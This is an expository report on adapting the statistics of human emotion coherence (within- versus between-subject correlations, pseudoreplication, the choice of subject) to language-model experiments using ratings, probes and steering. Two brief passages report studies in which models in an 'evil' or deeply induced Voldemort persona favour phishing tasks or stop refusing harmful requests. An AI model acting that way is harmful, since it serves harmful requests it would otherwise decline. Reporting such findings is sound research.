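# Adapting the statistics of human emotion coherence to language model experiments

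## What emotion coherence is and what is measured

Emotion coherence is the degree to which different components of an emotional response vary together. In people, researchers usually measure three components, which are experience, behaviour and physiology. Experience is how the person feels, which researchers measure by asking for a numerical rating. Behaviour includes facial expression, voice, posture and actions such as hitting someone. Physiology covers responses in the body outside the brain, such as heart rate, blood pressure, sweating and hormone levels. A man's coherence during an argument is high if his reported anger, voice and blood pressure rise and fall together, and low if his anger changes while the other two stay the same. Some authors use "concordance" or "synchrony" to mean much the same thing.

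The usual statistic is a correlation, r, which runs from −1 (one measure falls in a straight line as the other rises) to +1 (both rise together in a straight line). Mauss, Zerwas and colleagues (2024) reviewed about two decades of this research in *Coherence of emotional response systems*. In the studies whose methods they rate highest, experience correlated with behaviour at .49 on average and with physiology at .28. People varied widely. Some came close to perfect coherence, and others showed the reverse, with pleasanter faces when they felt worse. Much of the evidence comes from people watching films. For example, Mauss, Levenson and colleagues (2005) recorded all three components second by second in *The tie that binds?*.

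### Why the components might move together

Whether .49 is large depends on one's theory of emotion. Mauss and colleagues sort these theories into two groups and use an example from psychologist James Coan, in which a bear charges someone in the wilderness.

On the latent view, an emotion is an internal mechanism that causes the responses. The bear activates fear, and fear then produces the feeling, the pounding heart and the running. Statisticians call a variable latent when they infer it from its effects rather than observe it directly. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* illustrates the idea with a set of mediocre thermometers, whose readings roughly agree because the same temperature causes them all. Some theorists who hold this view think the mechanism is an evolved biological programme, while others think it is an appraisal, meaning a cognitive evaluation of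 the situation.

Hardly anyone holds the strongest version of the latent view. Paul Ekman, one of the view's best-known proponents, expected only some coherence, with large individual differences, and only in people who were not trying to hide what they felt. In the strongest version, coherence should grow with the intensity of the emotion, be equally strong for every pair of components, and depend little on the person or the setting. The gap between .49 and .28 fits badly with these predictions, and so do the people whose coherence is negative.

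*Emotion is an Entity at Both Biological and Ecological Levels* (2010), a reply to Coan, explains loose coordination without giving up the mechanism. It argues that social life affects a person's arousal, display and feeling differently, because that person and the people around them do not have equal access to each. For example, adults scold a child for scowling but not for a fast pulse, so the child learns to control their face.

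The emergent view involves no fear mechanism. The bear poses several problems at once, and the person's brain and body deal with each. Getting away requires a plan, running requires a body ready for effort, and a threat to life is worth remembering. The person then interprets these responses together as fear, possibly some time later. At the zoo, the same animal may prompt a feeling that the visitor calls fear, with hardly any change in heart rate and no urge to flee, because there is no need to run. The counterpart of the thermometers is an economic index, which summarises how firms are doing but does not affect their performance.

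Emergent theorists can still expect coherence some of the time. Situations that frighten people also tend to be ones where it helps to warn others and get away, so the responses will often coincide even if each has its own cause. *Toward an Integrative Psychometric Model of Emotions* adds a third arrangement, a network in which the components cause one another directly. In such a network, a pounding heart might make someone feel more afraid, and the fear might keep the heart pounding.

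Mauss and colleagues conclude that finding coherence does not imply a central mechanism. A little algebra shows why. Let E be experience and B behaviour, both scaled to have a variance of 1, and let L be the strength of a latent fear state on the same scale:

E = aL + u  
B = bL + w

Here u and w are noise, unrelated to L and to each other, so the correlation between E and B is a × b. If a and b are both 0.7, the correlation is .49, the average in the review. It is still .49 if L is replaced by S, how threatening the situation is, although nothing inside the person then links E to B. It is also .49 in a network where experience drives behaviour directly, B = 0.49E + w. We therefore cannot use the correlation to tell these three cases apart. A low correlation does not rule out a mechanism either, because noise in either measure pulls r towards zero.

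To choose between these accounts, a researcher needs more than correlations, such as an experiment that holds the situation constant and changes the supposed cause directly. This is difficult to do with a person's fear but much easier with a language model, which is one reason to adapt the statistics to language models.

### Inside each person or between people

The same data can also give opposite results, depending on whether the correlation is computed within each person or across people. An invented example has three people, each measured on three occasions.

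| Person | Experience | Behaviour | Average experience | Average behaviour | r inside the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 7, 8, 9 | 2 | 8 | +1 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 5 | +1 |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3 | 8 | 2 | +1 |

Calculating r starts with each value's distance from the mean of its measure. The numerator is the sum of the products of the paired distances, and the divisor is the square root of the product of the two sums of squared distances. For person A, the distances are −1, 0 and 1 on both measures, so the numerator is 2, the divisor is 2, and r is +1. Persons B and C also have an r of +1, so in all three people each rise in feeling comes with a proportional rise in behaviour.

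The correlation between the three people's averages is −1. The averages' distances from their mean are −3, 0 and 3 for experience and 3, 0 and −3 for behaviour, so the products add up to −18, and the divisor is 18. Someone with only the averages would report that people who feel more show less. Correlating all nine pairs together gives −0.8, because the differences between the three people contribute −54 to the sum of products and the changes within each person contribute only +6.

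The results in the table are consistent with each other. Person A might have an expressive face and tend to pick low numbers, while person C might be deadpan and tend to pick high ones. These habits create differences between people, but they don't affect the results when each person is compared only with themselves.

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and it also occurs in real data. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, give the trade-off between speed and accuracy as an example. People who answer faster than others also tend to be more accurate, but a person who speeds up makes more mistakes. Similarly, people with higher childhood intelligence drink more alcohol in later life, but this doesn't imply that drinking makes a person more intelligent. They add that a pattern across a group is sure to hold for its members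 only under a very strict condition called ergodicity, which most psychological data are unlikely to meet. *Averting the Next Credibility Crisis in Psychological Science* makes the same point about whole patterns of correlations, some of which may not describe any individual.

Theories of emotion coherence concern how a person changes between being calm and being emotional. Mauss and colleagues therefore prefer correlations within each person, and they note that studies across people have found correlations between experience and behaviour ranging from small negative to large positive. Correlations across people are still useful for a different question, such as whether people who generally feel more also generally show more. With a language model, researchers must first decide what counts as the person, and there are several candidates.

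### What there is to measure in a language model

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It processes the text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software then samples the next token by drawing it at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Because of this sampling, the same prompt (the text supplied at the start) can lead to a cheerful reply on one run and a flat reply on the next. Each text generated this way is called a sampled completion.

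Developers first train the network to predict a very large body of mostly human writing, then train it to write the assistant's part in conversations. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of its own model Claude Sonnet 4.5, argues that the first stage alone would favour some internal representation of emotion. A frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so tracking the customer's mood helps to predict the next words.

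The network turns incoming tokens into outgoing probabilities through a stack of layers. For every token position, each layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands, called activations. We can treat each list as a point in a high-dimensional space. Researchers have found that some concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in that space. A probe measures how far an activation lies along one such direction.

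Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, built probes for happiness and three other states in eight openly available models. For happiness they had each model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions twice, once under an instruction to adopt a sad character and once under an instruction to adopt a happy one. They averaged the activations for each version and took the difference, scaled by how much the activations varied within each version and then trimmed to length 1. Call the result v. The probe score of an activation h is

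s = h · v

which means multiplying the matching entries and adding them up. With two numbers in place of thousands, an activation of (2, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) give 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0.

For each of 171 emotion words, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character in that state. They averaged the activations over each set of stories and subtracted the average across emotions, which gave one direction per emotion. They also checked that these directions respond to meaning as well as to vocabulary. In one test, a user mentions having taken a painkiller, and only the number in the message changes, from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The emotion scores shifted with the dose.

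A probe score can be misleading, though, because its direction can pick up things unrelated to emotion. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) examined where emotion directions peak in ordinary text, using a model without assistant training. The peaks often fell on contractions such as "didn't" or on citation marks. Tokens without conceptual content accounted for 51.5% of the peaks, compared with 66.0% for random directions. The emotion directions did better than chance, but not well enough to justify trusting any single high score.

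Steering adds a multiple α of the same direction v to the activations while the model is writing. Since v has length 1, doing this at one layer always raises the probe score there by exactly α, so the useful test is whether the output changes. Martorell and Bianchi generated pairs of replies, steered in opposite directions, and asked a second model which reply better expressed the state. For happiness and the other three states, across all eight models, the judge picked the intended reply between 63% and 97% of the time.

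Steering changes the supposed cause while keeping the prompt fixed, an experiment that is very hard to do on a person. It shows that a particular direction can influence the output, but not that the model has one central emotion mechanism.

### Three measurements, and no assumption of feeling

Three measurements recur in this report. The first is the rating, the number a model gives when asked how strongly it is in some state. Martorell and Bianchi asked, "could you rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9", and averaged the ten digits, weighting each by its probability as the next token. A model that puts half its probability on 6 and half on 8 therefore has a rating of 7. Other researchers sample one digit, which adds random noise. The second measurement is the probe score, and the third is the emotion expressed in the text, which a human reader or a judge model can score.

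The language model measures correspond only loosely to the three human components of experience, behaviour and physiology. The rating takes the place of reported experience, and expressed emotion takes the place of behaviour. The probe score is not a close match for physiology, because activations are more like brain activity. Mauss and colleagues leave brain activity out of their list of response systems because every emotional response is realised in it. In much the same sense, the activations produce both the rating and the text. Unlike heart rate, which comes from a separate organ with other functions, a probe score measures an intermediate stage of the computation that produced the rating it is correlated with.

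The measurements also overlap in ways that can inflate agreement. Ratings and expressed emotion are both measured from text. Researchers also usually find a probe's direction by contrasting emotional texts, which builds in some agreement between probe scores and expressed emotion.

The prompt can have the same role that the situation has on the emergent view. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) describes how a compliant model may endorse whatever attitude its prompt presents, so that its self-report follows the prompt and reveals no stable property of the model. If its behaviour in the same session also follows the prompt, the self-report and the behaviour will agree. In the algebra above, S accounts for this agreement without L.

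None of the three measurements requires assuming that a model feels anything. A rating is a weighted average of digits, a probe score is a sum of products, and a judge scores text. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of an emotional person and depend on internal representations of emotion concepts. They explicitly say that this does not imply subjective experience. A high score also need not reflect the model's own state, or even the assistant character's. Their emotion directions track whichever emotion is relevant at a given point in the text, so the score for "sad" can be high because the user's dog has died.

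Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, agrees that one can ask what role an internal state plays without first settling whether it is conscious. He thinks the evidence so far doesn't show what that role is. The states researchers have found might work like pleasure and displeasure, but they might equally be preferences, value judgements, attributions of feeling to someone else, or role-play.

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the emotion researchers Goldenberg and Gross (2026) find no sign in Anthropic's results that an emotion reorganises a model's processing, as fear in a person narrows attention and speeds up decisions, with effects that last through an episode. They do not count the lack of a body or of conscious feeling against a model. They suspect that the emotion directions are learned representations of what emotion words mean. If they are right, rating, probe score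 and text could still cohere fairly well, because a stored concept of sadness can influence all three.

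## What can count as a subject, a trial and a moment in a language model

To compute a correlation, a researcher needs paired values and a rule for which pairs belong together. For persons A, B and C, switching the rule changed r from +1 to −1. With people the rule is almost automatic, because we can see where one person ends and the next begins. A language model has no such visible boundary. One trained network may answer thousands of users at once, as a cheerful tutor in one conversation and a gloomy detective in another.

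### What the units do in a study of people

Suppose forty people each watch ten short films while researchers record their reported sadness, facial expression and heart rate every second. Each person is a subject, each viewing is a trial and each second is a moment.

A subject is the unit within which the components of an emotion could be coordinated. Anna's nerves and bloodstream connect her feeling, her face and her heart, but they don't connect her heart to Ben's face. If her heart rate follows Ben's expression, it is probably because they both watched the same film.

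Researchers can treat each trial as a separate source of variation. Anna's sadness during the sixth film should depend on that film and very little on the fifth, so ten films give about ten pieces of evidence about her. This is only roughly true, because she gets tired and a sad film may leave her low for a while. Researchers also can't repeat a trial exactly, because Anna will already have seen the film.

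Moments come in order, so with readings every second a researcher can test whether Anna's heart speeds up before or after her face changes, which unordered trials cannot show. However, readings from neighbouring seconds are similar, so three hundred seconds of heart rate hold much less information than three hundred independent readings.

Anna's body connects the components of her emotion, persists from one film to the next and holds her memory of what happened. In a language model, the trained network connects the components and persists across all the trials, but the text of the conversation holds the memory, and the emotion in that text usually belongs to a character.

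### The candidates and how they combine

The trained model consists of an architecture, which is the plan of the network, and weights, which are the numbers set during training. Every rating, probe score and text depends on the same weights, so the weights are a reasonable counterpart of Anna's nervous system. Unlike her nervous system, they don't change during a conversation. An assigned persona is a character that a prompt instructs the model to play, such as a nervous accountant. What happens in the second turn of a conversation can affect the ninth.

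A prompt corresponds to the film, and each sampled completion corresponds to one viewing. Each completion starts from the prompt alone, so a hundred completions of one prompt don't affect one another, provided that the software doesn't carry notes between conversations. This makes repeated trials easier to run with a model than with people, who remember earlier viewings.

A turn can serve as a trial or as a moment. Martorell and Bianchi generated 100 conversations of ten turns with each of their models. The turns are moments if the question is whether ratings and probe scores rise together over a conversation. They can also be treated as ten trials within one conversation, but these are poorly separated because the model processes all the earlier turns before it writes the next one. A person would remember being asked for a rating, but Martorell and Bianchi removed this source of carry-over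 by putting each rating question on a branch, so that neither the question nor the answer appears in any later turn.

Token positions only make sense as moments, not as subjects or trials, because readings at different positions in a text are far from independent, even where the words have little in common. The network uses attention to compute the activations at each position partly from what it stored at earlier ones. At the 101st token, for example, the openly available model Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026, *Where is the Mind?*).

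Token order gives a sequence but does not measure elapsed time. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) points out that the software can pause for any length of time between two tokens without affecting the output. A lag between a person's heart rate and facial expression can be measured in seconds, but the equivalent lag in a model is measured in tokens or turns.

Four combinations of these units are workable.

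| Subject | Trial | Moment | What varies | Which observations are dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Sampled completion of a prompt | None, because completions have no order | The prompt, and the sampled tokens within each prompt | Completions of the same prompt; all completions share the weights |
| Model | Conversation | Turn | The topic, the user's messages, the model's replies and the place in the conversation | Turns of the same conversation; conversations on the same topic |
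| Conversation | Turn | Token position | The latest message and reply, and the words at each position | Each position depends on earlier ones, and each turn on earlier turns; conversations with one model share the weights |
| Persona | Sampled completion of a prompt | None, because completions have no order | The description of the character, the prompt and the sampled tokens | Completions for the same persona or the same prompt; personas played by one model share the weights |

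In the first and last rows, a correlation over all the completions mixes differences between prompts with differences between completions of one prompt.

### The same text gives the same activations

Let x₁, x₂, …, xₜ be the tokens up to position t, including any hidden instructions, the user's messages and everything the model has written. Let W be the weights and hₜ the activations at position t in some layer. Then

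hₜ = f(x₁, …, xₜ; W)

where f is a long piece of arithmetic with no random step. Later tokens do not appear in the formula because, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains, these models process text strictly from left to right. Chance enters only afterwards, when the software samples the next token, xₜ₊₁.

Two completions of a prompt that asks for a story about a dog might begin "The dog ran home" and "The dog lay still". The activations on the prompt and on "The dog" are identical in both runs. They first differ at the third word, and only because the word is different. All variation between samples reaches later activations through the tokens.

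This limits where a researcher can look for coherence. Sofroniew and colleagues took some of their readings at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply begins. This is a sensible place to look for what might shape the reply, but the reading is the same for every completion of a given prompt. Suppose a judge scores the emotion in a thousand completions of one prompt. Even if the judge's scores vary, the probe score might be 2.0 every time, so the formula for r divides by zero. The researcher has to vary the prompt or take the reading inside the completion, where the sampled words have had some effect.

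Asking for the rating again on copies of the same conversation doesn't add another state to the study. A researcher who samples a digit a thousand times may get different digits, but they all go with the same probe score. The probability-weighted rating that Martorell and Bianchi use is the same each time.

The sampling settings also do not create new states by themselves. A seed fixes the software's sequence of random draws, and a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* tested each model under combinations of three temperatures, three seeds and three versions of the system prompt (the instructions placed before the conversation). Of these, only the system prompt can change the model's activations before it writes its first token.

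Rounding is the exception. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the largest source of such differences is batch size. A server processes several users' requests together, and how many it processes affects the order of the additions.

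Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much a model's output can vary with hardware and batch settings. They ran four models on maths and programming problems under 12 such settings, always taking the most probable token so that there was no random draw. The length of one reasoning model's answers to competition maths problems varied between settings with an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens when the model used BF16, a common 16-bit number format, but did not vary when it used 32-bit numbers.

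The large differences between runs started from small differences in probability. In one example, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so the runs continued with different words and processed different texts from then on. A researcher can avoid this by saving the tokens and feeding them back instead of generating the text again, though some noise in the probabilities remains. A shift of three percentage points, like the one for "know", would change a rating by 0.06 if that probability moved from the digit 6 to the digit 8.

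Rerunning a saved text is therefore like replaying the recording of Anna's session. It can show whether the equipment is reliable, but it does not count as another viewing.

### States that the text does not show

Anna might watch the same film on two days and feel worse on the second because she had slept badly. In the algebra of the three accounts of coherence, her state L can vary while the situation S stays the same. If S is the complete text that a model has processed, L cannot vary separately from S. The activations may well include a latent state of fear, but the text and the model's weights determine all of them, so a researcher has to intervene, for example by steering, to change L while keeping the text the same.

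Besides what the user sees, the complete text includes the developer's instructions, any hidden reasoning and any notes that a memory system inserts, such as the summaries of past interactions in one of the prompts in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026). Two chats can look identical on the screen but lead to different replies because the hidden parts differ, and it would be a mistake to attribute this to a mood.

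Activations can also contain information that a human reader would not find in the text. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues in which Claude had to write a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A direction associated with "rabbit" was already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Rerunning the same model on the text up to that point would produce this plan to use "rabbit" again. If a different model took over after the second line's opening words, "His hunger", it would receive the words without the plan and might end the line with "habit".

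*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) claims the converse, that different texts give different activations. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* cites a proof of this whose conditions hold for GPT-2, an early language model. Where the proof applies, the full set of activations contains the same information as the text. A single probe score contains much less, since many texts can have the same score, such as 2.0.

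A game of twenty questions shows how this differs from a human secret. A person picks an object at the start and keeps it in mind. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a game in which a language model is supposed to have picked the object, and the human asks some questions, gives up and asks what it was. Regenerating the model's reply sometimes produces a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. The activations just before the reply were the same both times, so they did not determine which object the model would name. A model could commit to an object by writing it in text hidden from the player, but the object would then be in the token sequence.

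The same test applies to reported feelings. Suppose a model writes that it was annoyed a moment ago, but on regeneration it sometimes writes "amused". Then the activations before the answer did not determine which of the two it would write. Getting "annoyed" every time would be harder to interpret. The context makes that answer very probable, but the reason might only be that the user has just asked why the model is so annoyed.

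Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment in which the text stayed the same and the stored activations changed. They gave the model Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which the assistant had gradually come to describe itself as conscious. They then shifted the activations stored at the assistant's tokens by about 15% along a direction associated with the ordinary assistant. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited model called itself a "language model" every time. They describe the result as preliminary. If it holds up, the model uses its stored states from earlier turns, rather than only inferring its character afresh from the words. Ordinary sampling could not distinguish the two explanations, however many samples were drawn, because in an unedited run the states always match the words.

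### Where philosophers place the subject

Philosophers disagree about which of these entities, if any, could have beliefs, desires or emotions. The number of subjects in the same data depends on the answer. Martorell and Bianchi's study, for example, has eight models, with one ten-turn conversation per model on each of 100 topics, for a total of 800 conversations and 8,000 replies.

If the subject is the trained model, the study has eight subjects. Beckmann and Butlin report three objections from the philosopher David Chalmers to treating the model as the subject: it is a mathematical function that need not be running anywhere, it stays the same throughout a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single character fits it. The second objection matters most here, because theories of coherence are about changes from calm to emotional, and the model's weights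 stay fixed while its response to the text changes. The model is still a sensible subject for questions about general tendencies, such as whether models that give higher ratings also write happier text.

The hardware is a poor choice of subject because a conversation may move between data centres and a processor may handle many conversations at once. Readings from a single machine would therefore mix unrelated texts.

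Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* reports his comparison with an online shopping cart, which is a real object that keeps its contents even though it runs on machines around the world. On this view each conversation thread is one subject, so Martorell and Bianchi have 800 subjects, and a within-subject correlation uses only the turns of one conversation. *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI* describes the same way of counting welfare subjects as one of several views, without arguing that any of them is true.

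Software sometimes switches to another model halfway through a conversation. Chalmers still counts one subject in that case, while Beckmann and Butlin count two, because the new model processes the transcript from the beginning and builds its own activations. Researchers who use probes have a practical reason to count two, since a direction found in one model's activations has no fixed meaning in another's.

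Conversations are unusual subjects, though. Shanahan observes that a self confined to one conversation is literally a transcript plus a program, and anyone can copy, edit or merge transcripts. A hundred copies of one transcript give a hundred identical readings, so copying cannot add subjects. Two branches of a conversation share everything before they split, so they are not fully separate subjects either. Conversations with one model also lack the differences in temperament that people have before the first film starts, because the conversations differ only in their text.

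Shanahan and colleagues apply emotion terms to the character a language model plays, not to the model itself. They describe the model as a simulator with no beliefs or goals of its own, playing characters that appear to have them. The text so far usually fits many characters, and each sampled token narrows the range. If this is right, a hundred completions of one prompt may contain a hundred different characters. A correlation across those completions would then be between subjects, although a researcher who treats the model as the subject would call it within-subject.

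Beckmann and Butlin think that some characters are more stable than this suggests. They cite Lu and colleagues, who had three models play 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. In one, Gemma 2 27B, four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. In all three, the direction that accounted for the most variation separated the usual helpful assistant from roles such as ghost and demon. Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" for a stable profile of values and traits that a model tends to settle into, and they propose two ways of counting subjects by persona.

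- On the instance-persona view, the subject is a stretch of one conversation with the same persona. If an assistant turns into a self-declared conscious being halfway through, there are two subjects and the researcher needs two correlations. A single correlation over all the turns could show the same reversal as the example with persons A, B and C.
- On the model-persona view, the subject is the machinery inside one model that produces a given persona. A researcher would pool every stretch in which that persona appears, across all the model's conversations.

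If the helpful assistant persona lasts throughout Martorell and Bianchi's conversations, the first view gives 800 subjects and the second gives eight.

There is some evidence that what a probe measures depends on the persona. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Gilg and colleagues on a direction that tracks how much a model favours a task. With the ordinary assistant, the score on this direction was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email, but with an "evil" persona it was high for phishing. A correlation computed from both personas' data together would not describe either persona.

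Assigning a character in the prompt may not be enough to create a new persona in this sense. In another study they cite, an assistant playing Voldemort still refused harmful requests, while a model pushed more deeply into the character did not. A hundred assigned characters could therefore be one assistant playing a hundred parts, so it would be rash to treat them as a sample of a hundred people.

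Jonathan Birch, whose argument Beckmann and Butlin summarise, doubts that anything persists through a conversation. He thinks the transcript and the shared weights are too little to link one run of the network to the next. A series of readings over ten turns would then have no single subject. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue against him that characters could plausibly have minds. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored activations carry far richer connections than the transcript, but they acknowledge that the same model can rebuild those activations almost exactly from the transcript. The connections may therefore matter a great deal to whether there is a mind, but they add no variation for a statistician to analyse beyond that in the text.

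Shanahan sees no need to choose one answer. When a model writes "I am still learning", "I" can only refer to something larger than the current conversation, because the learning would take place in later training. When the model denies an earlier remark that the user saw in another window, "I" refers only to the current conversation. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) notes that users feel able to recognise Claude from its behaviour without settling any of these questions.

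Researchers can also leave the philosophical question open, as long as they choose the subject before they look at the results. Choosing it afterwards is a risk on the persona views, where the subject's boundaries depend partly on consistent behaviour. A researcher who marked off a subject wherever rating and text agreed would guarantee high coherence within it.

### Thousands of samples from one model

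Someone who measures one man's blood pressure ten thousand times learns a lot about him but very little about men in general. Statisticians call it pseudoreplication when such measurements are counted as if they came from separate subjects. This mistake is easy to make with language models because another thousand completions take so little effort to generate.

Suppose the model is the subject and we want the average happiness rating across models. Write the rating from completion j of model i as

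yᵢⱼ = μ + mᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where μ is the average over all models, mᵢ is how far model i differs from it, and eᵢⱼ is the variation between completions. If these have standard deviations σₘ and σₑ, then with k models and n completions from each, the variance of the estimated average is

σₘ²/k + σₑ²/(kn)

More completions reduce only the second term. If σₘ is 1 and σₑ is 2, a researcher who treats 10,000 completions from one model as 10,000 subjects gets a standard error of 2/√10,000 = 0.02. The correct value is √(1 + 0.0004), or about 1.00, which is fifty times larger. Ten models with only ten completions each give a standard error of √(0.1 + 0.04), or about 0.37.

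The same reasoning applies to coherence, with each model's correlation in place of its average rating. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* correlated questionnaire answers with behaviour, such as risk-taking and honesty, in 11 models, with about 54 observations for each combination of model, task and questionnaire measure. The average correlation was .25, with a 95% confidence interval from .22 to .28, but individual models ranged from .75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The narrow interval applies only to the average of those 11 models. If correlations vary between models with a standard deviation of 0.4, which is roughly what such a range suggests, the standard error of the average for models in general is 0.4/√11 = 0.12. Allowing for the small number of models, the interval for that average runs from about −.02 to .52. The study also appropriately resamples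 whole models for conclusions that depend on differences between them.

Martorell and Bianchi estimate the association between rating and probe score separately for each of their eight models, then average the eight estimates. They also give each conversation its own starting level and trend over the turns, and each topic its own level, so that ten turns of one conversation are not treated as ten independent observations. They calculate several of their confidence intervals by resampling the topics. Those intervals therefore show how much the results might change with new topics, but not with new models.

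Even eight overstates the number of independent subjects, because the models come from three families (LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen), and members of a family share a developer and probably much of their training data. Researchers also can't draw a random sample of models, as surveys do with people, because there is no defined population of models.

A large sample from one model gives a precise estimate of that model's correlation, which is enough if the question is about, say, Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the conversation is the subject, each new conversation adds a subject, but the results apply only to conversations with that model. Similarly, a study with 500 completions for each of 20 prompts has 10,000 texts but only 20 situations, so a claim about emotional situations in general depends mostly on how well those 20 represent the rest.

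## Correlations between people, between models and between assigned personas

The simplest way to look for coherence is to take one value per component from each of many people. A researcher shows everyone the same film, asks each viewer how much joy they felt, counts how often each laughed, and correlates the two lists. A high between-subject correlation would mean that people who reported more joy than others also laughed more.

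Mauss and colleagues report that studies using this design in people have typically found weak or no correlations between experience and physiology. They also cite a study of 31 people in which joy correlated only .14 with laughter and .24 with smiles. Small samples are part of the problem. With 31 people, the 95% confidence interval around .24 runs from −.13 to .55, so the true correlation could plausibly be anything from slightly negative to fairly strong and positive. The choice of behaviour matters too, since people also laugh when they are amused, embarrassed or relieved.

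A larger sample would not remove the effect of people's habits. Suppose that everyone's rating and laughter follow their joy perfectly from moment to moment, and let F be a person's average joy. People still differ in how high they tend to rate, a, and in how readily they laugh, b, so their average rating R and average laughter B are

R = F + a  
B = F + b

If F has a variance of 1 across people, and a and b each have a variance of 2 and are unrelated, the correlation between R and B is 1/√(3 × 3) = .33. If people who rate high also tend to laugh easily, with a covariance of 1 between a and b, the correlation rises to 2/3, or .67. Everyone is perfectly coherent in both cases. Since habits like these can change the correlation, it is unsurprising that studies across people disagree.

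### From the group to its members

*Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* summarises a study by Fisher and colleagues (2018), which used six data sets to examine how often group correlations misdescribe individuals. Variances were up to four times larger within individuals than in groups, and the average correlation within individuals differed clearly from the correlation between them. The difference was most striking for fear and avoidance. Between people, the correlations were always positive, so more fearful people avoided more. Within individuals, one subgroup showed no correlation, and a few people seemed more likely to approach a situation when they feared it.

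The psychologist Peter Molenaar attributes such mismatches to a failure of ergodicity, which requires that everyone's responses follow the same statistical model and that the model stay the same over time. Molenaar and Campbell analysed a personality questionnaire that individuals had filled in repeatedly. Answers from large groups usually sort into five factors, the "Big Five" (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), but when each person's answers were analysed separately, the number of factors varied from person to person.

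The first condition fails whenever people differ in whether their facial expressions follow their feelings. Emotion violates the second condition almost by definition, because an emotional episode is a change from the person's earlier state.

Completions that one language model samples from one prompt satisfy both conditions, since they all come from the same distribution. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* found widely differing correlations, which showed that a set of different models does not satisfy both.

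### Models as subjects

The design closest to the human studies treats each model as one participant. A researcher could give twelve models the same hundred prompts, separately average each model's happiness ratings and a judge's scores for the happiness of its replies, and correlate the two averages across the twelve models.

Twelve models are rarely twelve independent cases, because a developer tunes all the models in a family with similar ideas about how an assistant should sound. If one company trains its models to be upbeat and claim no feelings, and another trains its own to be dry and take questions about feelings at face value, the data will form two clusters. The resulting correlation would reflect two companies' decisions, however many models each released.

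The size of the problem depends on how much family members resemble each other. Let n be the number of models, m the number in each family, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ the shares of the variation in ratings and in text that lie between families. For testing whether a correlation differs from zero, the effective number of models is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ₁ρ₂)

With twelve models in three families of four, and both shares at 0.7, the effective number of independent cases is 12/(1 + 3 × 0.49), or about 5. To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation has to reach .58 across twelve independent cases and .88 across five. Using one average per family is more cautious, but it leaves only three points and requires a correlation above .99.

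Models from the same developer can also differ in coherence. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, the two Claude models had the highest and lowest average correlations of all 11 models. The shares in the formula have to be estimated from data, and with three families any estimate will be very uncertain.

The same study separates differences between models from changes inside them. For model m under condition i, with self-report x and behaviour y, it fits

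y = β₀ + β_within(x − x̄ₘ) + β_between x̄ₘ + error

where x̄ₘ is the model's average self-report. In one comparison, models with higher average scores for neuroticism took fewer risks in a card game. The standardised slope between models was 0.63 in the expected direction, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 1.05. Inside a model the slope was −0.05, with an interval that included zero. Someone choosing which of several models to use might find the first result helpful, but it gives no reason to expect that a model will become more cautious when it reports more neuroticism. Even the first result is shaky, since it comes from 11 models and is one of eight such comparisons. The only other significant slope between models ran against the theory.

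Probe scores are not comparable between models. The usual remedy is to rescale them so that every model averages zero, but this removes the differences between models that the design is meant to correlate. The design therefore works for ratings and expressed emotion, but it could include activations only with some independent way of putting the probes on a common scale.

### Personas as subjects

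Personas avoid the problem of scale, because one model plays all of them and the same probe applies throughout. A researcher can also easily create hundreds of them. Whether personas should count as separate subjects is disputed, but the correlation can be computed either way. Serapio-García and colleagues are well known for using this approach in personality research. According to *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, such studies link a model's questionnaire answers to the text it generates by giving it matching persona descriptions for both.

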